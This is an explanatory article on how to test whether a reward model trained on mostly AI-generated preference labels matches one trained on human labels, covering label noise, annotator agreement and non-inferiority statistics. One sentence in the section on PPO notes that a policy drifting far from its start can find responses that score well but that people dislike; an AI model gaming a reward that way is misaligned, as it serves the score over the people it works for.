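# Measuring whether a reward model trained on mixed human and AI labels matches one trained on human labels

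## What a mixed-label reward model is and what it could mean to match a human-trained one

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models use it, usually in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so that a person doesn't have to judge every answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced the standard example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

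In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that a typical contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, and that much of the first batches is thrown out. Because human rankings are so expensive, developers increasingly have another language model make most of the comparisons and people make a small share. A preference judgement from a person is a human label, and one from a language model standing in for a person is an AI label. A mixed-label reward model learns from many AI labels and a smaller number of human labels. Whether it is as good as a model trained only on human labels depends on how "as good" is defined and on which other models the developer trains for comparison.

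### From preference pairs to scores

Each preference pair in the training data consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better response. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, and developers replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number.

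A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the pairs to the numbers. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

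$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the label marks as better and $y_l$ is the other one. A pair on which the better response leads by one point adds 0.31 to the loss, a tie adds 0.69, and a pair on which the better response trails by one point adds 1.31. The adjustment is largest where the scores contradict the label most.

This loss doesn't depend on who gave the label, so if a developer simply pools the two kinds, an AI label has the same weight as a human one. If the AI labeller errs consistently in one direction, the reward model then learns that error as if it were a human preference.

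### What developers do with the scores

In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The language model that writes the responses, called the policy, does not change. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 16 responses per prompt and 113 reward models.

The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the policy in small steps towards higher scores. PPO maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it learned from, and a policy that drifts far enough will find responses that score well but that people dislike.

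Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the Bradley-Terry loss in terms of the policy's own probabilities, replacing the score with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting point. A DPO experiment with mixed labels is therefore evidence about the labels, but only indirect evidence about a reward model trained on them.

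### How a language model labels a pair

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a prompt containing instructions, the text, two numbered responses, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They took the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. The result is a soft label, such as 0.6 against 0.4, which keeps some information about how strongly the model preferred one response.

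The order of the responses affected the AI labels. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two responses and queried the model again, their largest labeller (PaLM 2 L) chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and their smallest (PaLM 2 XS) in 56%. They therefore queried every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Even so, they estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

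Swapping the order of the answers corrects only for order bias. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that AI labellers can also favour long answers, or answers from models similar to themselves. Collecting more AI labels does not help with this, because a labeller that favours length will keep doing so. A few human labels provide an outside reference that shows the direction of the error.

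It is less obvious how to use the human labels. Xia and colleagues warn that mixing a small number of them into a large volume of AI labels does not, in general, correct the bias. Their own method has the AI labeller judge the human-labelled pairs as well. On those pairs, the difference between the loss under AI labels and the loss under human labels estimates how much the AI labels distort training, and the method subtracts that estimate from the loss on the large AI-labelled set. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead gave the AI labeller worked examples in its prompt, using human-labelled pairs similar to the one being judged. They also used the human-labelled set to find the kinds of pair on which the current reward model failed, then had the AI labellers judge more pairs of those kinds. "Mixed-label model" thus covers several training methods, and evidence that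 a model trained with one of them matches a human-trained model does not automatically apply to the others.

### Four models to compare

Suppose a developer has 50,000 preference pairs, of which people labelled 2,000 and a language model labelled the other 48,000. Any human labels used for testing must be in addition to those 2,000, because a reward model can't be properly tested on pairs it was trained on. A proper comparison involves four reward models.

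| Model | Training labels | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-label | 2,000 human and 48,000 AI | The candidate |
| Full-human | 50,000 human | The reference |
| Small-human | The 2,000 human labels only | Tests whether the AI labels added anything |
| AI-only | The 48,000 AI labels only | Tests whether the human labels added anything |

Suppose the mixed-label model picks the response that people preferred on 70% of new pairs and the full-human model does so on 71%. This near match supports mixing only if the mixed-label model also beats both the small-human model and the AI-only model. If the small-human model also reaches 70%, the 48,000 AI labels contributed nothing that this test can detect. Perhaps the base model already had most of the needed ability, so any labels would have been enough. If instead the AI-only model reaches 70%, the AI labeller was good enough alone and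 the human labels were unnecessary, at least for these prompts. The mixed-label model may also score below the small-human model, which would mean the AI labels did harm, and a developer who hadn't trained that control would not notice.

The AI-only model uses 48,000 training pairs, while the others use 50,000. A developer can have the language model label the remaining 2,000 for very little money, so that the mixed-label and AI-only models differ only in the source of those labels.

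All the models should share a base model, the same training settings and, apart from the small-human control, the same pairs, because these choices can affect performance. In controlled runs by Malik and colleagues, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat ones built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at judging mathematics. A second pass through the data also sometimes helped, although the usual advice is to stop after one.

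For summarisation, Lee and colleagues started their human-label and AI-label reward models from different checkpoints, choosing for each the one that gave it higher accuracy. The accuracy gap between the two models was 5.1 percentage points. From their figures, it would have been 6.3 points had both started from the human-label model's checkpoint and 4.5 had both started from the AI-label model's. Using the best recipe for each label source is defensible, but the resulting gap is slightly different from the effect of changing the labels alone, and changes of this size could decide whether a mixed-label model counts as a match.

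### Why raw scores cannot settle the matter

Two reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can rank responses to every prompt identically and still give the same response different scores, so we can't test whether they match by comparing raw scores. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to both doesn't change it, and the constant can differ between prompts. If $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)$ for any function $f$ of the prompt, then $r$ and $r'$ fit the labels equally well.

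Suppose one model gives two responses 2.0 and 1.0 while another gives them −3.0 and −4.0. The models agree completely on this pair, because both give the first response a 73% probability of being preferred. On the next prompt, the second model's scores might be six points higher than the first's. Average scores therefore can't show whether two models match, and neither can a correlation of raw scores across prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the preferences, the developers shifted their reward model's scores before reinforcement learning so that the contractors' sample answers averaged zero. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that for models that judge images and text, a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts or checkpoints.

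The constants don't matter in use. Best-of-n compares responses to a single prompt, so the constant cancels. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt also have the same optimal policy under the penalised objective that PPO maximises. Two reward models can still be compared by how they rank the responses to one prompt. The margins between those responses can also be compared, but with more caution, because less consistent labels produce smaller margins even where the ranking is the same.

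### Three things that "matches" can mean

Since the scores themselves are not comparable, a claim that a mixed-label model matches a full-human one has to be about the results of using the scores. In practice, people make one of three such claims, and they often switch between them.

One possible meaning of a match is that the mixed-label model agrees with people as often as the human-trained model does. To test this, the developer sets aside human-labelled pairs, runs both models on them, and compares their held-out accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which a model picks the response the person preferred. Two models that are each right on 70% of pairs may be right on different pairs. The result also depends on the particular annotators and their prompts, and noise in those annotators' labels limits how well the test can distinguish two models.

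Another is that the model scores as well on a public test set, where the prompts and judges are not the developer's own. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built one such set from 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, and a second from questions with checkable answers, such as code that must pass unit tests. Equal scores on such tests are reassuring about general ability, but they are much weaker evidence about whether 48,000 AI labels have moved the model away from the preferences of the developer's own annotators.

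Developers usually care most about the claim that the two reward models produce equally good policies. Frick and colleagues call this comparison the "ultimate test" of a reward model but say it is prohibitively expensive, since each reward model needs its own trained policy and someone has to judge the results. This claim neither implies the other two nor follows from them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a good policy often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model. Conversely, Malik and colleagues found that reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve a policy under PPO when the reward model and the policy had started from different fine-tuned versions of the same Llama base model. The claim also needs a stated use, because a reward model good enough for choosing among 16 responses may not be good enough for thousands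 of steps of PPO.

### The missing reference

All three claims refer to a full-human model, which nobody has in the running example. Building one would take another 48,000 human labels, and the developer mixed in AI labels to avoid that expense. A developer who could afford the full-human model would probably deploy it instead of the mixed one.

The usual workaround is to corrupt some of the labels in a dataset that people have already labelled in full. Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI labeller, restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs, and compared the resulting policies with an "oracle" trained on the original labels. This gives an exact reference on identical pairs and is the closest published design to the example here, although it used DPO and related methods instead of a separate reward model, and a far larger human share than 2,000 in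 50,000. The design's weakness is that random flips have no direction, so they largely cancel over many pairs, whereas a labeller that favours long answers is wrong the same way each time. Xia and colleagues also ran a version with a small language model as the AI labeller and a larger one in place of the human. The errors in that version were more realistic, but it involved no human preferences.

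A developer can also pay for human labels on a random sample of the AI-labelled pairs, say 5,000 of them, and train one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels for those pairs. This uses the right prompts and annotators. It shows how the two kinds of label compare at 5,000 pairs, but the developer still has to guess whether the gap would widen or close at 50,000.

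## Agreement with held-out human labels

To measure held-out accuracy in the running example, the developer might buy 1,000 more human-labelled pairs and use them only for testing.

### Choosing pairs and counting ties

The developer should assign each prompt, with all its pairs, either to training or to the test, because one prompt usually yields several pairs. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), professional designers compared images from four generators for each design brief, in all six possible pairings. If a developer splits such pairs at random, training may include "A beats B" and "B beats C" while the test includes A against C. The reward model can then get the test pair right by memorizing how A and C fared in training, which doesn't show how well it performs on new prompts.

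Test data can leak into a mixed-label model's training in two further ways. The 48,000 AI-labelled pairs may include test prompts. If the AI labeller is given human-labelled examples in its prompt, as in Liu and colleagues' method for Skywork-Reward-V2, those examples may include test pairs.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the usual definition of accuracy. For a set $S$ of held-out pairs, with $y^+$ the response the person preferred and $y^-$ the other one,

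$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x, y^+, y^-) \in S} \Big( \mathbb{1}[r(x, y^+) > r(x, y^-)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[r(x, y^+) = r(x, y^-)] \Big).$$

A pair counts as 1 if the model ranks it as the person did, 0 if it ranks it the other way, and one half if it gives both responses the same score. Reward models rarely produce exact ties, but the half point means a model that gives every response the same score gets 50%, the same as guessing.

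People often find two responses equally good. Zhu and colleagues left out the pairs on which their designers tied. This removes some of the closest pairs, so accuracy is higher than it would be if the annotators had to choose. Two held-out accuracies are comparable only if both tests treated ties the same way.

### How random noise shrinks a gap

The label noise rate, ε, is the chance that a single label differs from the judgement it is meant to record. Suppose for now that ε is the same for every pair and that annotators' slips have nothing to do with the model's errors. A model with true accuracy $a$ agrees with the label when both are right, which has probability $a(1-\varepsilon)$. It also agrees when both are wrong, because a pair has only two possible answers, and this has probability $(1-a)\varepsilon$. Measured accuracy is the sum:

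$$m = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

For two models tested on the same labels, the ε at the front cancels, so

$$m_1 - m_2 = (1-2\varepsilon)(a_1 - a_2).$$

At a label noise rate of ε = 0.25, a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a measured accuracy of 70%, and one with a true accuracy of 85% has a measured accuracy of 67.5%, so noise halves the gap between them. Even a model that always finds the true preference scores only 75%. If the mixed-label model scores 70% and the full-human model scores 71%, their true accuracies are 90% and 92%. A developer who will accept a true shortfall of at most one point therefore has to detect a half-point difference in measured accuracy, which takes many more than 1,000 test pairs.

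The factor 1 − 2ε also appears in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the DPO loss that divides by this factor to correct for random label flips. At ε = 0.5 the divisor is zero and no correction is possible, because labels that are randomly flipped half the time contain no information.

Turning the formula round gives $a = (m - \varepsilon)/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. The correction needs what Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assumed: a known noise rate, and independence between the labeller and the model. Developers rarely know ε, but they can estimate it from how often two annotators agree. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is $A = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, and

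$$\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}\big).$$

*TripScore* (2025) applied the three-answer version of the correction to judgements of travel plans. The human annotators agreed with each other 71.7% of the time, which implies that each matched the truth 83.9% of the time. The correction raised a model's agreement with people from 60.3% to 68.9%. The corrected figure depends heavily on ε. A measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of 83% if ε is 0.20, 90% if it is 0.25, and 100% if it is 0.30.

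### Agreement between annotators is not a ceiling

A reward model can agree with human labels more often than two annotators agree with each other, though researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a model can reach. If each annotator independently mislabels a fraction ε = 0.25 of the pairs, two annotators agree 62.5% of the time, while a perfect model agrees with either one 75% of the time. Agreement between annotators is lower because both make errors.

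Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to test whether agreement between annotators limits a model's score. Two simulated annotators labelled 1,000 training items between them, a simple classifier learned from those labels, and both annotators labelled 100 test items. On average the classifier scored 0.67 against each annotator's labels on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. The classifier could still score higher when the annotators had different thresholds, but it scored lower when it lacked a variable that mattered enough to their decisions. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, found that agreement between human raters underestimates the ceiling by more as noise increases. At the highest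 noise level in his simulation, a perfect essay scorer reached 0.80 on a scale where 1 is full agreement, while two human raters reached 0.48 with each other.

Beating the agreement between annotators is therefore not very impressive for a reward model. In the example, any model with a true accuracy above 75% does so, which makes it more reliable than one annotator judging the pair once. A majority vote of three such annotators would be right 84% of the time. The calculation also defines the truth as what the annotators would choose if they never slipped, so a high score shows that the model reproduces their judgement more consistently, but can't show that its judgement is better than theirs.

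A claim of better-than-human accuracy needs a stricter test, which Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) give in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*. They proved that annotators' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement with each other, provided that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. They also proved that a model's true accuracy is at least its accuracy against the annotators' combined labels, provided that where the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the error. So if the model's accuracy against the combined labels exceeds the square root of the average agreement, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. That threshold is 79% when agreement is 62.5%. The table gives measured accuracy at ε = 0.25 with independent errors.

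| True accuracy of the model | Against one annotator | Against a majority of three | Against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.0% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 85% | 67.5% | 74.1% | 77.8% |

Even the perfect model can't pass 79% against single labels, and the 90% model needs a panel of five.

Ceilings computed from a panel can also be wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' data, all five designers agreed on 17.3% of pairs, four agreed on 36.1%, and the vote was 3–2 on 46.6%. The paper reports a single designer's accuracy as 74.1% and describes this as agreement with the majority of the other four. But the figure is the average share of votes on the winning side, which includes the designer's own vote. On a 3–2 pair, the other four are tied 2–2 for each designer on the winning side, and each designer on the losing side disagrees with a 3–1 majority. If ties count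 as half, agreement with the other four is about 60%. The small preference model that Zhu and colleagues trained reached 61.1%, so it was probably much closer to a single designer than it appears when compared with 74.1%.

Zhu and colleagues also calculated that a predictor would score 76.7% if it were right whenever at least four of the five designers agreed and guessed on 3–2 pairs. They treat any accuracy above 78% on their data as a probable sign that test pairs leaked into training.

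### When the errors are not random

The noise formula gives every pair the same chance of a flipped label, which conflicts with the Bradley-Terry model used to train reward models. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that this model gives each response a fixed value, to which each annotator adds a personal bias. The closer the two values are, the more easily a bias reverses the choice. Under this model, an annotator picks the worse response 12% of the time when its value is two points lower and 27% of the time when it is one point lower.

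Two good reward models are also most likely to differ on close pairs. Suppose that half the test pairs are clear, with ε = 0.05, and half are close, with ε = 0.45, so that the average is still 0.25. Both models are right on 99% of the clear pairs. On the close pairs, one is right 81% of the time and the other 71%. Their true accuracies are again 90% and 85%, but their measured accuracies are 73.6% and 73.1%, so the gap is half a point instead of 2.5. Two annotators would agree on 70.5% of all the test pairs. The formula then gives a noise rate of 18% instead of 25%, so the correction fails too.

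Annotators sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates differences of interpretation from other sources of variation between annotators, and notes that people often read the same text differently on subjects such as toxicity and hate speech. If 60% of annotators want short answers and 40% want full ones, there is no single true preference that would make either group's labels errors.

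Zhu and colleagues tested whether their designers fell into camps like this by looking for a cycle in each brief's majority votes, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Random voting would produce a cycle in about 21% of briefs. Camps with opposed tastes would produce more, and a weak shared taste with individual noise would produce fewer. The rate was below 21% on all nine criteria, significantly so on four, so a shared ordering with individual noise describes these designers reasonably well. A developer whose data have several responses per prompt and several annotators per pair can run the same check.

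People's choices may also be less settled than either view implies. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 participants compare AI responses and then explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the response the participant had rejected, and participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. This suggests that many participants were not strongly committed to their choices, though it does not show that the original choices were arbitrary.

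The most serious problem for a mixed-label model is an error that people and the AI labeller share. The simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026), a method for training with a biased AI labeller, gives the human labels random noise and the AI labels a bias in one direction. If real labels behaved this way, comparing the AI labels with human test labels would reveal the bias. Some biases can be detected like this. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an AI labeller's agreement with people rose from 63.0% to 69.3% when the response that people preferred moved from first to second place in the prompt.

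A preference for longer answers is harder to detect, because people can share it. *AudioJudge* (2025) cites earlier work in which both people and language models preferred longer answers when the content was otherwise equal, and it found the same preference in every speech model it tested. Evidence on recent AI labellers conflicts. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the measured bias towards longer answers ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred shorter ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a bias below 0.011 for all 21 models it covers, but it uses a different measure and a single set of instructions, and it warns against generalising. Developers would therefore have to test the particular labeller they use.

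A bias that a reward model shares with annotators can make it score higher than a more accurate model. Suppose annotators flip 25% of labels at random on ordinary pairs, but on one pair in ten they prefer a longer, worse answer 75% of the time. Model A ignores length and is right on 90% of pairs of both kinds. Model B is also right on 90% of ordinary pairs but always picks the longer answer on the misleading ones, so its true accuracy is 81%. Model A agrees with 66% of the labels, and model B agrees with 70.5%, which is 4.5 points more. Collecting more test pairs would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

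When errors can overlap like this, the correction for noise can't recover the true accuracy. Lam and Stork derived bounds for the case where labeller and model are not independent. With two possible answers, a measured accuracy of 70% and a noise rate of 25% are compatible with any true accuracy from 45% to 95%, depending on how often the model's errors coincide with the annotators'.

### How noisy public preference data is

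Published noise rates for the same dataset can differ widely because researchers obtained them in different ways. HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose between two replies in a conversation, has at least four published rates.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanlab, software that flags labels a trained classifier confidently contradicts. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trains ten reward models on HH-RLHF and counts the pairs on which their average score contradicts the label. It also quotes the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers. Wu had participants relabel HH-RLHF pairs and compared their choices with the existing labels. The table converts the two agreement rates to noise rates using the formula above,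 assuming that both sides are equally noisy.

| Source | Finding for HH-RLHF | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples | 39% |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models scored against the label | About 25% |
| Wang and colleagues, quoting Anthropic | Researchers and crowd workers agreed 63% of the time | 25% |
| Wu | New participants matched the labels 56.1% of the time | 33% |

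The 39% figure is the least reliable. Pan and colleagues' method scores single responses, while HH-RLHF records comparisons. A good reply that lost to a better one is labeled "rejected", and a classifier that sees only that reply could reasonably flag the label even though no annotator made a mistake. Cleanlab's flags also need checking by people. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that when crowd workers reviewed labels the same technique had flagged in ten common test sets, only 54% were wrong. Pan and colleagues' estimates for other datasets range from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% for SHP, and they report no human review of any of them.

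Wang and colleagues checked their figure with GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs where their reward models most strongly supported it, and on 16.4% of the 500 where they most strongly opposed it. This is good evidence that many of the labels are odd. But ten models trained on the same data will all learn the majority's preferences, so they will score a sincere minority preference like a labeling mistake, and GPT-4 may share the majority's preferences.

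The noise estimates based on agreement rates are the best of these figures because they come from actual human judgements. They put the noise rate in HH-RLHF at 25% to 33%. Other datasets are cleaner. Wang and colleagues quote 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labellers, which implies a noise rate of about 16%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the noise rate in most real annotation between 5% and 20%, which fits OpenAI's labellers but is too low for HH-RLHF.

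### Testing on the same annotators

A reward model trained on human labels learns its labellers' individual habits as well as general preferences. If the same people label the test pairs, learning those habits raises the model's measured accuracy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* measured this effect by dividing OpenAI's labellers into five groups, training reward models on four groups at a time and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on labellers in the training groups and 69.6% on held-out labellers.

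That 2.8-point difference is larger than most gaps a developer would want to detect between a mixed-label and a full-human model. In the running example, the full-human model can learn the annotators' habits from 50,000 labels, and the mixed-label model from 2,000. The full-human model's one-point lead, 71% against 70%, could come entirely from familiarity with the annotators.

The effect can be stronger when annotators also write the examples. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) reports that language-understanding models failed to generalise to examples written by annotators whose work was not in the training data. Labelling a pair reflects the individual annotator less than writing one does, so the 2.8-point figure is the better guide here.

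A developer can remove the advantage the full-human model gets from learning its annotators' habits by holding out annotators as well as prompts. Whether to do so depends on whom the annotators represent. If they are a small sample standing in for millions of users, their habits are noise and the test should use new people. If they are the company's own trained reviewers, applying a policy the system is supposed to follow, the full-human model's lead is real because it has learned something useful.

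### Several annotators, or only the confident pairs

Asking several people about each test pair and taking the majority lowers the noise rate. If each annotator's label flips independently with probability ε = 0.25, the five-point gap between the 90% and 85% models appears as 2.5 points against one annotator, 3.4 against a majority of three and 4.0 against a majority of five.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) provides a rough test of whether real labels behave this way. Its labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If their errors were independent, and OpenAI's researchers were about as noisy as the labellers, the majority vote of three labellers should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. The actual figure was 77%, up from 72% for one labeller. Random flips seem to explain most of the disagreement in that dataset, although this comparison would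 not detect a bias that labellers and researchers shared.

Majority voting doesn't make human labels more reliable when people have no common preference. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) collected judgments from fifteen listeners on each pair of synthetic speech clips, then compared the majority verdicts of two random halves of each panel. The halves agreed 81% of the time on an older dataset with audible flaws, but only 53% of the time on clips from current commercial systems, barely better than chance.

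A majority vote also counts a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous choice, so it tests only whether the model predicts what most people prefer. A developer can instead keep the split as a soft label, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does for four public datasets with several annotations per pair, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. The developer can then check whether the model gives about 60% probability to a response that three of five people chose.

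A developer might keep only the pairs on which annotators were confident or unanimous to get clean labels at lower cost. This raises every model's accuracy and can hide the difference the test was meant to find. In the earlier example with clear and close pairs, a developer who kept only the clear ones would measure 94.1% for both models and conclude that they match, although one is ten points worse on the close pairs.

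Close pairs are informative in training too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, annotators' low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but dropping them made the reward model less accurate. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2 pairs, which keeps the close pairs in the test and shows whether a model falls short on them.

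## Testing for a match when human labels are few

Suppose the developer tests both models on the 1,000 held-out pairs. The mixed-label model agrees with the human label on 70% of them and the full-human model on 71%. The two models choose the same response on 800 pairs, so only the other 200 can show a difference in agreement. Of those, the mixed-label model agrees with the human label on 95 and the full-human model on the remaining 105. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for two classifiers judged on the same items, compares this split with what a fair coin would produce. It gives a p-value of 0.52, which doesn't establish that the models match.

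### Why a non-significant difference proves little

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a high p-value can result from two equal models or from a test too small to detect a real difference. The one-point gap has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 3.8-point shortfall to a 1.8-point lead. If the mixed-label model's measured accuracy were really two points lower, a test on 1,000 pairs would miss the difference 71% of the time, and a test on 200 pairs would miss it 90% of the time. A developer who wants to report "no significant difference" can therefore make that result more likely by collecting fewer labels.

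*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found the same problem in comparisons between language models. If one model wins 56% of the votes in a small pilot on Chatbot Arena, a later test needs about 731 votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Pairs of models there typically get 500 or fewer. Lee recommends reporting such a comparison as underpowered.

### A non-inferiority test

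A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the mixed-label model is worse than the human-label model by at least $m$, the non-inferiority margin. The developer may claim a match only if the data rule this out. The margin sets how small a shortfall must be to count as a match, and the developer has to fix it before seeing the results.

Write $\hat g$ for the measured accuracy of the mixed-label model minus that of the full-human model, $d$ for the share of pairs on which the two models choose differently, and $n$ for the number of human-labelled test pairs. With a one-sided 5% test, the developer can claim a match if

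$$\hat g - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{d-\hat g^2}{n}} > -m.$$

The left side is the lowest plausible value of the gap, given the data. In the example it is −1 − 2.3 = −3.3 points, which is below −2, so the developer can't claim a match at a two-point margin. This doesn't show that the mixed-label model is worse, because the data are also consistent with it leading by 1.3 points. The test set is too small. Even if the two models were equal, a test on 1,000 pairs would support a match only 41% of the time.

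The choice of margin can decide the result. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses two points because that was the smallest margin a paired comparison on its 2,000 items could resolve. That makes the test feasible but doesn't show that a two-point loss is harmless. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) justifies its margin better. It compares compressed versions of code-writing models on 542 tasks with a margin of three points, which is less than the smallest improvement from moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one (5.2 points).

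The small-human model is the natural baseline for setting a mixed-label model's margin. Suppose the small-human model scores 66% and the full-human model 71%. With a five-point margin, a mixed-label model that had learned nothing from its 48,000 AI labels could still count as a match. A two-point margin requires it to make up at least three of the five points between the small-human and full-human models.

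Results close to the margin need care. The verdicts on the compressed models hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, a narrow range, and a stricter version of the test gave p-values of 0.051 for two of the model sizes. Besides a pass-or-fail verdict, a developer can report the smallest margin at which the test would succeed, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the example that margin is 3.3 points, and readers can judge whether a loss of that size matters.

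### What the disagreement rate can show without human labels

The gap in accuracy comes entirely from the pairs on which the models choose differently. Let $q$ be the share of those pairs on which the mixed-label model picks the response that the person preferred. Then

$$g = d\,(2q - 1),$$

so the gap can never be larger than $d$ in either direction. Measuring $d$ takes no human labels, because the developer only has to run both models on a large pool of unlabelled pairs and count how often they differ. If they differ on 1.5% of pairs, the mixed-label model can't be more than 1.5 points worse, and it passes a two-point margin at no labelling cost. Label noise doesn't weaken this result, since the bound holds for true accuracy as well as measured accuracy. It does apply only to the kind of prompts and responses in the pool.

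If the models differ on 20% of pairs, the bound only says that the gap is at most 20 points, so the developer needs human labels. The number of pairs required for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, assuming that the true gap is zero, is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, d}{m^2}.$$

The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance that the test succeeds when the models are equal. For $d = 0.2$ and $m = 0.02$, the formula gives about 3,100 pairs.

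Label noise greatly increases the number of pairs the test needs. At a noise rate of ε = 0.25, random flips halve every gap in measured accuracy, so a true two-point margin shows up as one point and the test needs about 12,400 pairs.

| Disagreement rate | Pairs needed, no label noise | Pairs needed, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 770 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 1,550 | 6,200 |
| 20% | 3,100 | 12,400 |
| 30% | 4,600 | 18,500 |

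These figures rest on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that there is no true gap between the models. If the mixed-label model were one point worse, which is within the margin, the true gap would be one point from the margin instead of two, and the test would need four times as many pairs. The second is that noise is the same on every pair. Two good models tend to differ on close pairs, where annotators are least consistent. If ε were 0.40 on the pairs where the models differ, the two-point margin would appear as 0.4 points, and the test would need about 77,000 pairs.

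People don't have to label every pair, because a pair on which the models agree adds nothing to the gap between them, whatever its label. The developer can run both models on 12,400 pairs and have people label only the 2,500 or so on which the models differ. Without label noise, about 620 of the 3,100 pairs would need labels. Lee proved that when the signal is spread evenly across kinds of prompt, no way of allocating judgements does much better than sampling in proportion. Here the signal is concentrated in the 20% of pairs on which the models differ.

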